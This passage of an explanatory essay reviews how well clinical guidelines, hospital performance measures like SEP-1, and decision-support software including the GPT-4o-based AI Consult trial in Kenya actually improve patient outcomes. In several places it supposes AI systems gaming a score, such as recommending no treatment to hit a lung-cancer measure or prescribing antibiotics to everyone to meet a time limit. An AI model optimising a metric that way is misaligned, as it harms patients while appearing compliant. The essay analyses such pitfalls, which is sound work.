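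Cardiology guidelines are not much better supported, despite the field's reputation for large trials. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology ...* (Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) found that 14.1% of the recommendations in 76 American and European guidelines from 2013 to 2024 had Level A evidence, and 46.0% rested on expert opinion alone. The usual benchmark is an earlier count, *Levels of Evidence Supporting American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association ...* (Fanaroff, Califf and colleagues, 2019), which found Level A evidence behind 8.5% of American recommendations and 14.2% of European ones. Even among Class I recommendations, the shares were only 14.2% and 21.5%.

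| Guidelines | Source | Graded recommendations | Share with top-grade evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pediatrics, US | Cincinnati Children's | 236 | 10.6% |
| Gastroenterology, US | Saito and colleagues | 2,609 | 13% |
| Cardiology, US and Europe, 2013–2024 | Gomes and colleagues | 10,923 | 14.1% |
| Cardiology, US, current in 2019 | Fanaroff and colleagues | 2,930 | 8.5% |
| Cardiology, Europe, current in 2019 | Fanaroff and colleagues | 3,399 | 14.2% |

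The grading systems differ, so the table can't be used to rank the specialties. Some sensible advice will never be tested in trials, so the table also doesn't show that nearly 90% of recommendations are doubtful.

Fanaroff and colleagues compared 16 American heart guidelines with their predecessors and found that the share of recommendations backed by the strongest trial evidence (Level A) had not grown. The median was 11.7% in the older editions and 9.0% in the newer ones. They considered whether the share might fall even as knowledge grew, because each trial could settle one question while raising several new ones, but the number of Level A recommendations had barely changed either. Some of the guidelines with the least Level A evidence are in surgery. *Assessing the Evidence Behind Guidelines in Cardiothoracic Surgery* covers 24 guidelines, including the 2025 guideline on procuring donor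 lungs, which has 35 recommendations, none supported by Level A evidence.

When evidence is weak, how firmly a panel words its advice depends partly on the panel's method. Among recommendations based on low-quality evidence, Yao and colleagues compared those that panels labelled as consensus with those labelled as evidence-based. ACC/AHA panels made 58% of their consensus recommendations strong (115 of 200), compared with 38% of their evidence-based ones (117 of 304). Yao and colleagues judged 56% of the consensus recommendations to be inappropriately strong, compared with 31% of the evidence-based ones.

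The cancer guidelines show the same pattern, but less clearly. Panels made 32% of consensus recommendations strong, compared with 27% of evidence-based ones. The gap is small, and the paper's odds ratio of 2.9 (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 7.8) appears only after a statistical model accounts for which guideline each recommendation came from. The two groups may also differ in ways that the "low quality" label doesn't capture, because these societies turn to consensus when evidence is scarcest. Still, developers who use expert consensus to fill gaps in guidelines should expect experts to express more confidence than the evidence supports.

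### Why few recommendations change when many practices fail

Herrera-Perez and colleagues found 396 reversals, about a quarter of the trials of established practices they reviewed. Cardiology guideline panels reversed 0.3% of their strongest recommendations and downgraded 8.9%. These findings are compatible because the trial reviews calculate rates among tested practices only, while the revision studies calculate them among everything a panel recommended, tested or not.

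As a made-up example, take a guideline with 100 strong recommendations. Suppose that researchers test 20 of them before the next edition and that 24% of those fail, which is about five. If the panel acts on half of the failures in time, it changes two or three recommendations. The share that changes because of new trials is the product of three numbers:

share tested × share of those that fail × share of failures the panel acts on = 0.20 × 0.24 × 0.5 = 2.4%

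Nobody had tested 80% of the advice, but someone comparing only the two editions would conclude that about 98% of it had held up.

The two kinds of study also cover different periods. Neuman and colleagues followed each recommendation through a single revision, and the median time for an update was six years, according to Cardiovascular Business. The trial reviews include practices of any age, and the reversed cancer treatments that Haslam and colleagues studied had been in use for a median of nine years. If panels retained 80% of recommendations at every revision, about half (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) would be left after three. This estimate is probably too low, since recommendations that survive one revision are presumably more likely than average to survive the next.

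Guideline panels revise slowly. According to the preamble to the *2016 AHA/ACC Guideline on the Management of Patients With Lower Extremity Peripheral Artery Disease*, full revisions follow roughly five-year cycles, and a guideline counts as current until the societies update or replace it. The societies check new data more often and can publish a focused update, but a recommendation can still remain in force for years after a trial has contradicted it.

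### Beta-blockers before surgery

Surgery strains the heart, and beta-blockers reduce the strain, so giving them before an operation seemed sensible. In 1999 a team led by the Dutch researcher Don Poldermans published DECREASE I, a trial in high-risk patients having vascular surgery. The team had stopped the trial early because patients on the drug seemed to survive much better.

The practice quickly gained official support. According to *Clinical practice guidelines* (Medical Xpress, 2014), a US government agency rated it the second most relevant for patient safety in 2001, and the ACC/AHA called for wider use a year later. *Quantity Over Quality* (Esposito, Selker and Salem, 2015) reports that it then became a quality measure for American hospitals. Larger studies in 2005 and 2006 failed to reproduce the benefit, and the ACC/AHA downgraded its recommendation in 2006.

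The decisive test was a trial in 190 hospitals, reported in *Effects of extended-release metoprolol succinate in patients undergoing non-cardiac surgery (POISE trial)* (POISE Study Group, 2008). It randomized 8,351 patients to a beta-blocker or placebo, starting two to four hours before surgery. The main outcome, which combined cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and cardiac arrests, occurred in 5.8% of patients on the drug and 6.9% on placebo. But according to NEJM Journal Watch, 3.1% of the beta-blocker group died from any cause, compared with 2.3% on placebo, and 1.0% had strokes, compared with 0.5%. That is about one extra death for every 125 patients treated, though a panel that concentrated on heart attacks could still see a benefit.

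Esposito and colleagues note that the European Society of Cardiology's guideline went on giving perioperative beta-blockade a Class I recommendation after POISE, and that the American societies also continued to recommend it. The main evidence that beta-blockers saved lives came from the DECREASE trials, in which the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam reported multiple instances of scientific misconduct in September 2012. *Perioperative beta blockade in noncardiac surgery* (2014), a review for the American guideline, found that beta-blockers cut the risk of cardiovascular death by 83% in the DECREASE trials (relative risk 0.17). In the other trials, the relative risk was 1.25 (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.71), which suggests possible harm.

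In August 2013 the European and American cardiology societies issued an interim *Joint Statement* (European Society of Cardiology) that doctors should not routinely start beta-blockers before surgery. The European society attached the statement to its 2009 guideline. An AI system that looks up documents would miss the statement if its operator had stored the original guideline rather than the amended copy.

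The European guideline changed on 1 August 2014, more than six years after POISE and nearly two years after the misconduct report. The *2014 ESC/ESA Guidelines on non-cardiac surgery* (European Society of Cardiology, 2014) no longer recommended beta-blockers for patients having low- or intermediate-risk operations, but still allowed doctors to consider starting the drug before high-risk surgery in some patients. In *Perioperative β blockade*, Cole and Francis (2014) complained the same month that the European changes had been slow. The permission for high-risk surgery is easier to understand given that the American review found too little trustworthy evidence about starting the drug two or more days before surgery.

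An AI system designed to follow the European guideline would have kept recommending a harmful treatment for most of those six years. One designed to follow the latest trial would have done better in 2008, but it would also have adopted the treatment in 1999, before the guideline panels did. Mark Neuman, who also studied this episode, told Medical Xpress that panels had trusted limited trials too much and were under pressure to define best practices for quality measurement. Scoring AI systems on guideline concordance could add to that pressure.

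### Beta-blockers after a heart attack

The results of recent trials of beta-blockers after a heart attack were confusing as they came out. REDUCE-AMI, published in April 2024, the month the American committee finished its literature search, randomized 5,020 patients with normal ejection fractions. Of those assigned a beta-blocker, 7.9% died or had another heart attack, compared with 8.3% of those assigned none. A few months later, a French trial, ABYSS, seemed to favor continuing the drug. It enrolled 3,698 people who had been taking a beta-blocker since an earlier heart attack and told half of them to stop. Of those who stopped, 23.8% died, had a heart attack or stroke, or were admitted to hospital for a cardiovascular problem, compared with 21.1% of those who continued. Most of the difference came from hospital admissions, and deaths were almost equal.

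In August 2025, investigators presented two more trials at the same congress, with opposite main conclusions. REBOOT, which analyzed 8,438 patients, found no benefit from beta-blockers (hazard ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.22). BETAMI-DANBLOCK, which analyzed 5,574, found a benefit (0.85, 0.75 to 0.98), mainly because fewer patients on beta-blockers had another heart attack. An AI system that updated its advice on each new trial would have had to choose between them.

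The trials were not quite comparable. Both accepted some patients with slightly weakened hearts, whom the drug may well help, and BETAMI-DANBLOCK also counted strokes and unplanned artery procedures. The pooled analysis that November cleared up much of the confusion by including only patients with normal ejection fractions and counting the same events for all of them. It found little or no benefit. It left out ABYSS, which tested stopping the drug rather than starting it, so it gives less direct guidance about patients who have taken a beta-blocker for years without trouble.

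When Jernberg called for a change in 2026, the American guideline still gave the drug a Class 1 recommendation. The European guideline, from 2023, is more tentative and advises doctors to consider routine use whatever the ejection fraction (Class IIa). The delay in updating the guidelines is much easier to defend than the one after POISE, because the pooled analysis was recent and found no sign of serious harm. But if the Americans keep to a five-year cycle and publish no focused update, the next full revision will come in about 2030. Until then, an AI system that leaves the drug out for these patients will contradict a strong recommendation in the American guideline and a weaker one in the European guideline.

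## Observational studies: do patients who receive guideline care do better?

A guideline with some bad recommendations could still be a good target if patients whose care follows it do better overall than patients whose care doesn't. Many studies have compared the two groups, and in most of those on heart disease, the patients who received guideline care did better. But these studies are observational, meaning that researchers compared patients whose doctors had already decided how to treat them.

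### Hospitals that follow heart guidelines

Peterson, Roe and colleagues (2006), in *Association Between Hospital Process Performance and Outcomes*, studied 64,775 patients with unstable angina or a type of heart attack in which the artery is usually only partly blocked. The data came from 350 American hospitals between 2001 and 2003. The researchers scored each hospital on nine treatments with ACC/AHA Class I recommendations, four of them drugs for the first 24 hours and five of them prescriptions at discharge. The score was the share of eligible cases in which the hospital gave a treatment, excluding patients with a recorded reason not to have it. The average score was 74%.

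In the quarter of hospitals with the lowest scores, 6.3% of patients died before discharge, compared with 4.2% in the quarter with the highest. Patients at low-scoring hospitals were slightly older and sicker, so the researchers adjusted for more than 20 characteristics, including age, kidney function, blood pressure and earlier heart disease. After adjustment, each 10% increase in a hospital's score was associated with 10% lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.90, 95% confidence interval 0.84 to 0.97).

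The drugs themselves can't explain all of this, because the study counted only deaths in hospital, and a prescription written at discharge can't prevent those. Yet hospitals that more often prescribed clopidogrel, an anti-clotting drug, at discharge had fewer deaths, and this correlation (−0.36) was the strongest for any of the nine treatments. Peterson and colleagues suggested that adherence might partly reflect a hospital's culture, or how quickly it adopts new treatments.

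Correlations for individual drugs were a poor guide to which ones worked. Intravenous glycoprotein IIb/IIIa inhibitors, which stop platelets from clumping, had one of the strongest correlations with lower mortality (−0.34), but American guidelines have since stopped recommending them for routine use. The correlation for beta-blockers was close to zero, although trials at the time supported their use.

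Other studies from the period also linked high scores to better survival. *Performance Measures Have a Major Effect on Cardiovascular Outcomes* (2007), a review, found a strong association between higher adherence and better outcomes in almost all the studies it covered. The Commonwealth Fund describes a Harvard study in which high scores for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia care were associated with 7% to 15% lower odds of death.

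### Cancer measures and survival

*Hospital‐level compliance with the commission on cancer’s quality of care measures* (2021) examined eight measures from the Commission on Cancer, which accredits American cancer programs. For six of the eight, patients whose care met the measure lived longer, which the paper attributes to the good evidence behind most of the measures. But hospitals with higher compliance did not consistently have better survival, even on some of the well-supported measures.

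One measure covered lung cancer that has spread to lymph nodes in the middle of the chest, for which guidelines recommend starting with chemotherapy, alone or with radiation, rather than surgery. It counted any patient who did not have surgery first as compliant, including the 16.4% of eligible patients who had no treatment at all, so an AI system could get a perfect score by recommending no treatment. Partly because the "compliant" group included these untreated patients, it had markedly worse survival.

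### Why the associations are often small

Werner and Bradlow (2006), in *Relationship between Medicare's hospital compare performance measures and mortality rates*, found much weaker links between hospital performance and mortality than Peterson and colleagues did. They compared 3,657 hospitals on ten measures that Medicare, the American public insurance program for older people, published for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. Hospitals at the 75th percentile on the heart attack measures had 30-day mortality 0.6 percentage points lower than hospitals at the 25th, and one-year mortality 1.2 points lower. The differences were at most 0.2 points for heart failure and 0.5 points for pneumonia.

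Even an effective treatment would produce only a small difference in mortality between hospitals. Suppose one hospital gives a drug to 90% of eligible patients and another gives it to 80%. If the drug lowers mortality by half a percentage point, as ACE inhibitors did in the trials of heart-attack patients, mortality at the two hospitals should differ by a tenth of that, or 0.05 percentage points. A weak association between use of a recommended treatment and mortality is therefore poor evidence that the treatment doesn't work.

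The heart attack gaps were too large to come from the treatments alone. Werner, Bradlow and Asch (2008), in *Hospital Performance Measures and Quality of Care*, compared the one-year differences with those predicted from the underlying trials. For most heart attack measures, the observed difference was three times the predicted one. They concluded that high-scoring hospitals were doing other, unmeasured things well. Some of the excess could also come from differences between patients that the adjustment missed.

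A hospital's score is useful to someone choosing where to go even if they don't know why patients there do better. An AI developer needs to know why, because a system that always recommends the guideline treatment doesn't provide experienced nurses or a well-run emergency department. If two thirds of the advantage comes from such things, software that raises the score will deliver at most the remaining third.

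Some performance measures have little to do with treatment. Gregg Fonarow and colleagues (2007) tested the five ACC/AHA performance measures for heart failure in 5,791 patients at 91 American hospitals, as Phillips describes in *Payers for Performance, Beware!*. None of the five predicted death within 60 to 90 days of discharge. Only one, a prescription for an ACE inhibitor or a similar drug, predicted the combined outcome of death or readmission. According to The Hospitalist, the other four were an assessment of heart function, discharge instructions, advice to stop smoking, and anticoagulants for patients with an irregular heartbeat. A hospital can score perfectly on discharge instructions by handing every patient a leaflet. Two or three months is also a short time to see the benefit of quitting smoking.

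### SEP-1: a guideline turned into a payment rule

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs and kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States. In 2015 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, introduced a measure of sepsis care called SEP-1, adapted from the bundle of treatments promoted by the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international guideline effort. *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* (Rhee, Train and colleagues, 2025) describes the measure's requirements.

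Within three hours of meeting the criteria for severe sepsis, a patient must have:

- a blood test for lactate, which rises when tissues are short of oxygen;
- blood cultures, to identify the infection;
- antibiotics;
- 30 milliliters of fluid per kilogram of body weight, if blood pressure is low or lactate is at least 4 millimoles per liter. For someone who weighs 70 kilograms, that is about two liters.

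If the first lactate result is above 2, staff must repeat the test within six hours. Patients in septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, also need a documented re-examination and, if their blood pressure stays low, drugs to raise it. Scoring is all or nothing, so a hospital that gives antibiotics in ten minutes but misses the second lactate test fails that case.

At first, CMS paid hospitals for reporting their compliance rates, regardless of how high the rates were. Healio's *Changes to SEP-1 sepsis management bundle spark concern among experts* (2023) notes that these rates have been public since 2018. In August 2023, CMS announced that it would add SEP-1 to the Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program, which it says adjusts Medicare payments to about 3,100 hospitals. Compliance during 2024 affected payments from October 2025. Under the Quality Reporting Center's *Fiscal Year 2026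 Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program Quick Reference Guide* (2023), the achievement threshold is 59.7% and the benchmark, the level for full credit, is 84.4%. SEP-1 is one of six measures in the safety category, which makes up a quarter of a hospital's total score.

AI developers have adopted the same target. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) reviews tools that might help hospitals comply with SEP-1, and reports average compliance of about 49%.

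### How easier cases make the bundle look lifesaving

Compliance is harder with sicker patients, partly because SEP-1 requires more steps for them. Suppose staff complete each step on time in 90% of cases, independently of the others. Then 73% of patients who need only the lactate test, cultures and antibiotics will receive compliant care (0.9³), compared with 48% of patients in shock who need all seven steps (0.9⁷). Slower diagnosis adds to the gap, since a feverish patient with an obvious infection gets antibiotics sooner than a confused one without a fever.

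The table shows how this could affect the mortality figures, using 1,000 invented patients, half of them straightforward and half complex. In this example, 10% of the straightforward patients and 30% of the complex ones die whether or not staff complete the bundle. Staff complete it for 80% of the straightforward patients but only 40% of the complex ones.

| Patients | Compliant care: deaths / patients | Noncompliant care: deaths / patients |
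|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | 40 / 400 (10%) | 10 / 100 (10%) |
| Complex | 60 / 200 (30%) | 90 / 300 (30%) |
| All | 100 / 600 (16.7%) | 100 / 400 (25%) |

Even with full compliance, 200 of the 1,000 patients would still die. Anyone who sees only the bottom row will conclude that the bundle prevents a third of deaths, and might predict that full compliance would lower overall mortality to 16.7%, saving 33 lives. Comparing patients of similar complexity corrects this error, but only if the records show which patients were complex.

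The bias can also make guideline care look worse than it is, when staff pay most attention to the sickest patients. In a study of patients with sepsis and low blood pressure at 34 hospitals, 35.7% of those who received compliant care died, compared with 24.8% of the rest. After adjustment, the odds ratio for death fell from 1.61, which suggests harm, to 0.72, which suggests benefit, though the confidence interval (0.47 to 1.10) included 1, or no effect.

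### The evidence on SEP-1

That study is one of 17 in a systematic review by Ford, Morrison and colleagues (2025), *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance*. They searched for studies of SEP-1 and mortality up to November 2024 and found no randomized trials. Twelve of the 17 compared patients who received compliant care with patients who did not. Five of these studies found a benefit in at least some patients, and seven found none. The reviewers rated none of the 17 at low risk of bias, and concluded that no moderate- or high-level evidence links SEP-1 to lower mortality.

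Some of the favorable results are implausibly large. In a study of 164 patients in Indonesia, 42% of those who received the full bundle died, compared with 89% of those who didn't. The researchers did not adjust for how ill the patients were, and a set of basic steps is unlikely to save nearly half of all sepsis patients.

The best evidence for SEP-1 comes from Townsend and colleagues (2022), who used Medicare records from 3,241 hospitals. Before adjustment, 21.7% of patients with compliant care died within 30 days, compared with 30.3% of the others. The researchers then matched patients with similar illnesses and severity, which reduced the gap to 5.7 percentage points, or one fewer death for every 18 patients. Ford and colleagues call this the most compelling study in SEP-1's favor, but point out that the patients with noncompliant care were still much more likely to be in shock after matching.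 Among patients in shock, 38% of those who received the six-hour bundle died, compared with 35% of those who did not. If the bundle prevented as many deaths as the matched comparison suggests, it would probably have lowered mortality among these patients, who were the sickest.

Rhee and colleagues looked for clinical complexity that databases miss by having clinicians read the full charts of 590 adults with sepsis from the emergency departments of four teaching hospitals. Of the patients with noncompliant care, 53% had arrived without a history of fever or chills, compared with 36% of those with compliant care. Patients with noncompliant care were also more likely to be confused, to need a procedure such as a breathing tube, or to have another acute illness. The researchers then added these differences to their analysis in stages.

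| Adjusted for | Odds ratio for death with compliant care (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| No patient characteristics | 0.60 (0.37 to 0.98) |
| Demographics and existing illnesses | 0.71 (0.42 to 1.18) |
| Plus source of infection | 0.71 (0.43 to 1.20) |
| Plus severity of illness | 0.86 (0.50 to 1.49) |
| Plus complexity of the case | 1.08 (0.61 to 1.91) |

The starting figure of 0.60 happens to be the odds ratio in the invented example, where the bundle has no effect. A study that stopped adjusting after existing illnesses would still have suggested a sizable benefit, and many databases contain little data beyond those illnesses.

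However, the confidence interval in the last row is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm, so the result doesn't prove that SEP-1 is useless. Among patients in shock, the odds ratio hardly changed with adjustment (0.52 before and 0.53 after), though this group was too small for a firm conclusion. The analysis might also have adjusted for too much. If slow treatment caused some patients to deteriorate until they needed a breathing tube, adjusting for the tube would hide part of the harm.

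Studies of what happened when CMS introduced SEP-1 avoid much of this difficulty, because they compare all of a hospital's sepsis patients before and after the change rather than comparing easy cases with hard ones. They also come closer to what a developer needs to know, which is whether patients benefit when someone pushes doctors to comply. *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management Bundle* (Rhee, Yu and colleagues, 2021) followed 117,510 patients at 114 hospitals. About 20% died or went to hospice care both before and after SEP-1, and the trend over time didn't change. In a second large study, at 11 hospitals, 4.0% of patients died, compared with the 3.9% expected from the earlier trend.

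Doctors responded to SEP-1 by ordering more lactate tests and giving more broad-spectrum antibiotics, but survival did not measurably improve. Before-and-after studies can miss an effect if something else changed at the same time, or if compliance rose too little to change outcomes. The randomized trials of software that promotes recommended care are a better test.

### The case for keeping SEP-1

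SEP-1's defenders have answered some of these criticisms. Townsend and colleagues argued that adjusting for vague symptoms was unnecessary, because the clock starts only once a doctor has documented a suspected infection. A patient whose sepsis is hard to recognize would therefore have a later start. This would be a good answer if hospitals applied the rule consistently, but Ford and colleagues cite a study in which chart reviewers disagreed about the starting time in almost two thirds of cases.

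In *Patient Advocates Applaud SEP-1’s Adoption into the CMS VBP Program* (2023), the patient group Sepsis Alliance argued that the SEP-1 measure keeps hospital leaders and clinicians alert to possible sepsis. The same year, the Infectious Diseases Society of America and five other organizations recommended that CMS retire SEP-1 in favor of outcome measures. When CMS later considered new sepsis measures, including one based on outcomes, Sepsis Alliance supported them but wanted to keep SEP-1 as well, as the only national check on whether patients receive timely care.

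Outcome measures have problems too. Peterson and colleagues had warned years earlier that hospital death rates are unstable, because deaths are fairly rare and it is hard to adjust for how sick the patients were. A small hospital might look dangerous one year and excellent the next by luck alone. With a process measure, staff can at least see what to do differently.

Both sides have a stake in SEP-1. Rhee was the lead author of the position paper that called for the measure's retirement, and Rhee and colleagues describe the Townsend study as led by CMS, which runs the measure. But both sides agree about prompt antibiotics, which Rhee and colleagues regard as the most important element of the bundle, particularly for patients in shock. In their study, late antibiotics caused only 16.5% of the failures, while too little fluid caused 31.0% and a missing repeat lactate test 19.6%. An all-or-nothing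 score treats these failures as equally bad. Developers who want to use the sepsis guideline would do better to score prompt antibiotics separately than to train a system to complete the bundle.

### Antibiotics within four hours

A deadline for antibiotics can distort care. According to the American Hospital Directory's *Process of Care Measures*, Medicare's early hospital scores included the share of pneumonia patients who received their first antibiotic dose within four hours of arrival. Observational studies seemed to support this measure, since they had found that patients treated sooner were less likely to die. But doctors can't always tell within four hours whether a breathless patient has pneumonia, heart failure or something else, and the patients who are hardest to diagnose are often the frailest.

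The measure included only patients whom the hospital eventually diagnosed with pneumonia. Suppose 100 people arrive with a cough and shortness of breath, and 40 of them have pneumonia. A careful hospital waits for X-rays, treats 30 of the 40 within four hours and gives no antibiotics to the other 60 people. It scores 75%. A second hospital gives antibiotics to all 100 on arrival and scores 100%. The score doesn't count its 60 unnecessary prescriptions, which can cause side effects and contribute to antibiotic resistance.

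Emergency doctors complained that the rule pushed them to treat before they had a diagnosis, and researchers reported that more patients were receiving antibiotics for pneumonia they turned out not to have. The limit went up to six hours, and Medicare eventually dropped the measure. An AI system trained to meet the four-hour limit could learn to recommend antibiotics for everyone with a cough, and developers would not see the problem in its score.

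## Randomized trials of software that promotes recommended care

The sepsis studies did not settle whether pushing doctors toward recommended care benefits patients. Researchers have run more than a hundred controlled trials of decision support, most of them randomized. Doctors followed recommendations somewhat more often in most of these trials, but few trials were large enough to show whether patients fared better.

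### The record before language models

*Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 122 trials with 1,203,053 patients and 10,790 clinicians. Each trial compared usual care with software that worked inside the electronic health record, for instance by showing a reminder while a doctor was entering an order. In the typical control group, 39.4% of patients received the care the software recommended. The software raised that share by an average of 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6), so more than half of patients still didn't receive the recommended care.

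Gains varied widely around the average, ranging from 10 to 62 points in the most successful quarter of trials. They were larger in children's medicine and where few patients had been receiving the recommended care, but adjusting for both factors barely reduced the variation. A hospital therefore can't tell from these trials whether a particular system will work.

Thirty of the trials also reported clinical endpoints, which improved by a median of 0.3 points (interquartile range −0.7 to 1.9). The accompanying editorial, *How effective are clinical decision support systems?* (Sarkar and Samal, 2020), described this as no significant improvement, although Kwan and colleagues had reported the spread of results rather than a significance test.

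Some of these endpoints were patient outcomes, such as deaths, blood clots in the lungs and hospital readmissions. Others were surrogate outcomes, such as getting a patient's blood pressure or cholesterol below the level a guideline recommends, and meeting such a target is itself a form of guideline-concordance. The median of 0.3 points therefore only partly measures the software's effect on patients' health.

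Kwan and colleagues also counted any increase in recommended care as an improvement, without judging whether the recommendation was right. If software had prompted doctors to start beta-blockers before surgery, a rise in prescriptions would have counted as an improvement. Kwan and colleagues do advise hospitals to consider how strongly the recommended care is linked to patient outcomes before installing such software, because every extra alert makes doctors more likely to ignore the others.

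### Why a real benefit is so hard to detect

Suppose that a drug lowers a patient's risk of a heart attack from 10% to 8%, and that software gets the drug to an extra 5.8% of patients. The number of heart attacks prevented is:

0.058 × 0.02 = 0.00116, or about 1.2 per 1,000 patients

The software makes no difference to the other 94% of patients, who either would have received the drug anyway or still don't receive it, so including them lowers the average benefit.

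By the standard formula, a trial of the drug itself would need about 3,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting its effect. A trial of the software would need about 970,000 in each group, roughly 300 times as many, because the required number grows with the square of the dilution (1/0.058² ≈ 300). That is more patients than all 122 trials had combined. The number needed would usually be even higher, because most of the trials randomized clinicians or practices, and patients of the same doctor tend to receive similar care.

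A benefit of this size can still be worth having, since the software would prevent 1,160 heart attacks among a million patients. But the evidence for that benefit would have to come from trials of the drug, because the software trial would show only that more patients received it.

Dilution makes harm equally hard to detect. In the POISE trial, beta-blockers started shortly before surgery raised mortality by 0.8 percentage points. Software that got the drug to an extra 5.8% of surgical patients would cause about one extra death for every 2,200 surgical patients, and hardly any software trial could detect that. A trial of software that promotes recommended care is therefore likely to find no clear effect on patients, whether the recommendation is good, useless or moderately harmful.

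### AI Consult and the errors that physicians counted

Language models might do better than older software because they can read a clinician's notes and comment on almost any condition. One of the best-studied examples is AI Consult, a tool used at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree.

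When the officer finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis, OpenAI's GPT-4o model reads the notes and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal triggers a warning that the officer must acknowledge but can then ignore. The model's instructions include a summary of clinical guidelines, so AI Consult promotes guideline-concordance as well as giving more general advice.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied nearly 40,000 visits after Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of those visits without knowing who had used the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The paper's figures imply that about 49% of visits with the tool had a treatment error,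 compared with about 57% without it.

Physicians judged these to be errors from the notes alone. Their instructions described good treatment as "individualized and guideline-concordant", so they were partly checking for agreement with guidelines that the tool had been set up to promote. The physicians also often disagreed with each other. When two of them judged whether the same visit contained a treatment error, their agreement was 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

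The researchers also had a language model, GPT-4.1, rate the notes, which another language model had helped to shape. Its ratings showed a larger drop in treatment errors (22%) than the physicians' ratings did. Korom and colleagues suggest that this might reflect Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim for it.

About eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. Patient reports can also be misleading. Patients given a medicine that the physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted. A system trained to keep patients from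 seeking care elsewhere might therefore learn to overprescribe.

OpenAI funded the study, and several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda.

### The randomized trial of AI Consult

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reported a larger test of whether patients benefit. The trial randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 without it. It enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and the main analysis included 9,347 of them.

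The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. A patient's treatment failed if they returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned hospital or emergency care, or had a safety problem, ranging from an inappropriate prescription to death. Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Family physicians then decided which events counted, so even this outcome relied partly on expert judgment.

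Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had AI Consult and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), or about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. Fourteen patients in the AI Consult group died or were hospitalized, compared with 17 in the other group.

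The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which the dilution calculation shows was ambitious. In Korom and colleagues' study, AI Consult prevented treatment errors in about 72 of every 1,000 visits. For this to prevent 10 treatment failures per 1,000 visits, one in seven of those errors would otherwise have had to lead to treatment failure, although only 2% of all patients had a treatment failure. Even the adjusted estimate of 5 fewer failures per 1,000 would require one in 14, which is a reason to suspect that chance exaggerated the benefit.

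Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths. Co-author Alastair Denniston adds, in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up by themselves, so better decisions have little room to improve their outcomes. Benefits are easier to detect in hospital. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a trial of 15,965 patients in which software that warned doctors about patients at high risk of dying lowered 90-day mortality from 4.3% to 3.6%.

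So the Kenyan trial doesn't show that AI Consult is useless. The model cost about four US cents per patient. If it prevents 5 failures per 1,000 patients, that is about $8 per failure prevented, not counting the cost of installing and running the system.

Researchers can get a clearer answer from a smaller trial by making compliance the main outcome. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* describes a San Diego trial that randomized 66 emergency physicians to either receive or not receive a language model's feedback on their SEP-1 compliance. The primary outcome was compliance, and 30-day mortality was secondary. Because the evidence that SEP-1 saves lives is weak, even a large rise in compliance would not show that patients had benefited.

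### How the raw and adjusted results can point in different directions

In the Kenyan trial, the raw percentages slightly favor working without AI Consult, but the adjusted odds ratio favors working with it, probably because the two groups of patients were distributed differently across clinics. For example, the Zimmerman clinic accounted for 23% of patients in the AI Consult group and 9% in the other group, while the Pipeline clinic accounted for 2% of the AI Consult group and 13% of the other. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, this imbalance can distort the raw comparison, as the mix of straightforward and complex cases did in the sepsis studies.

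The table shows this with invented numbers. The software prevents a quarter of treatment failures at each of two clinics, but the group that uses it has more patients at the high-risk clinic.

| Clinic | With software: failures / patients | Without software: failures / patients |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 72 / 2,400 (3%) | 48 / 1,200 (4%) |
| Low-risk | 12 / 1,600 (0.75%) | 28 / 2,800 (1%) |
| Both | 84 / 4,000 (2.1%) | 76 / 4,000 (1.9%) |

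The bottom row suggests slight harm, but comparing patients within each clinic gives an odds ratio of about 0.74.

Agweyu and colleagues' model makes a similar correction across 16 clinics and also allows for differences between officers, so the adjusted figure is the better estimate. The estimated effect favored AI Consult at 14 of the clinics, but the model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average, so this agreement is weaker support than it would be if each estimate had been calculated separately. The confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio includes 1, so the trial does not establish a benefit.

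### Better notes and unchanged prescriptions

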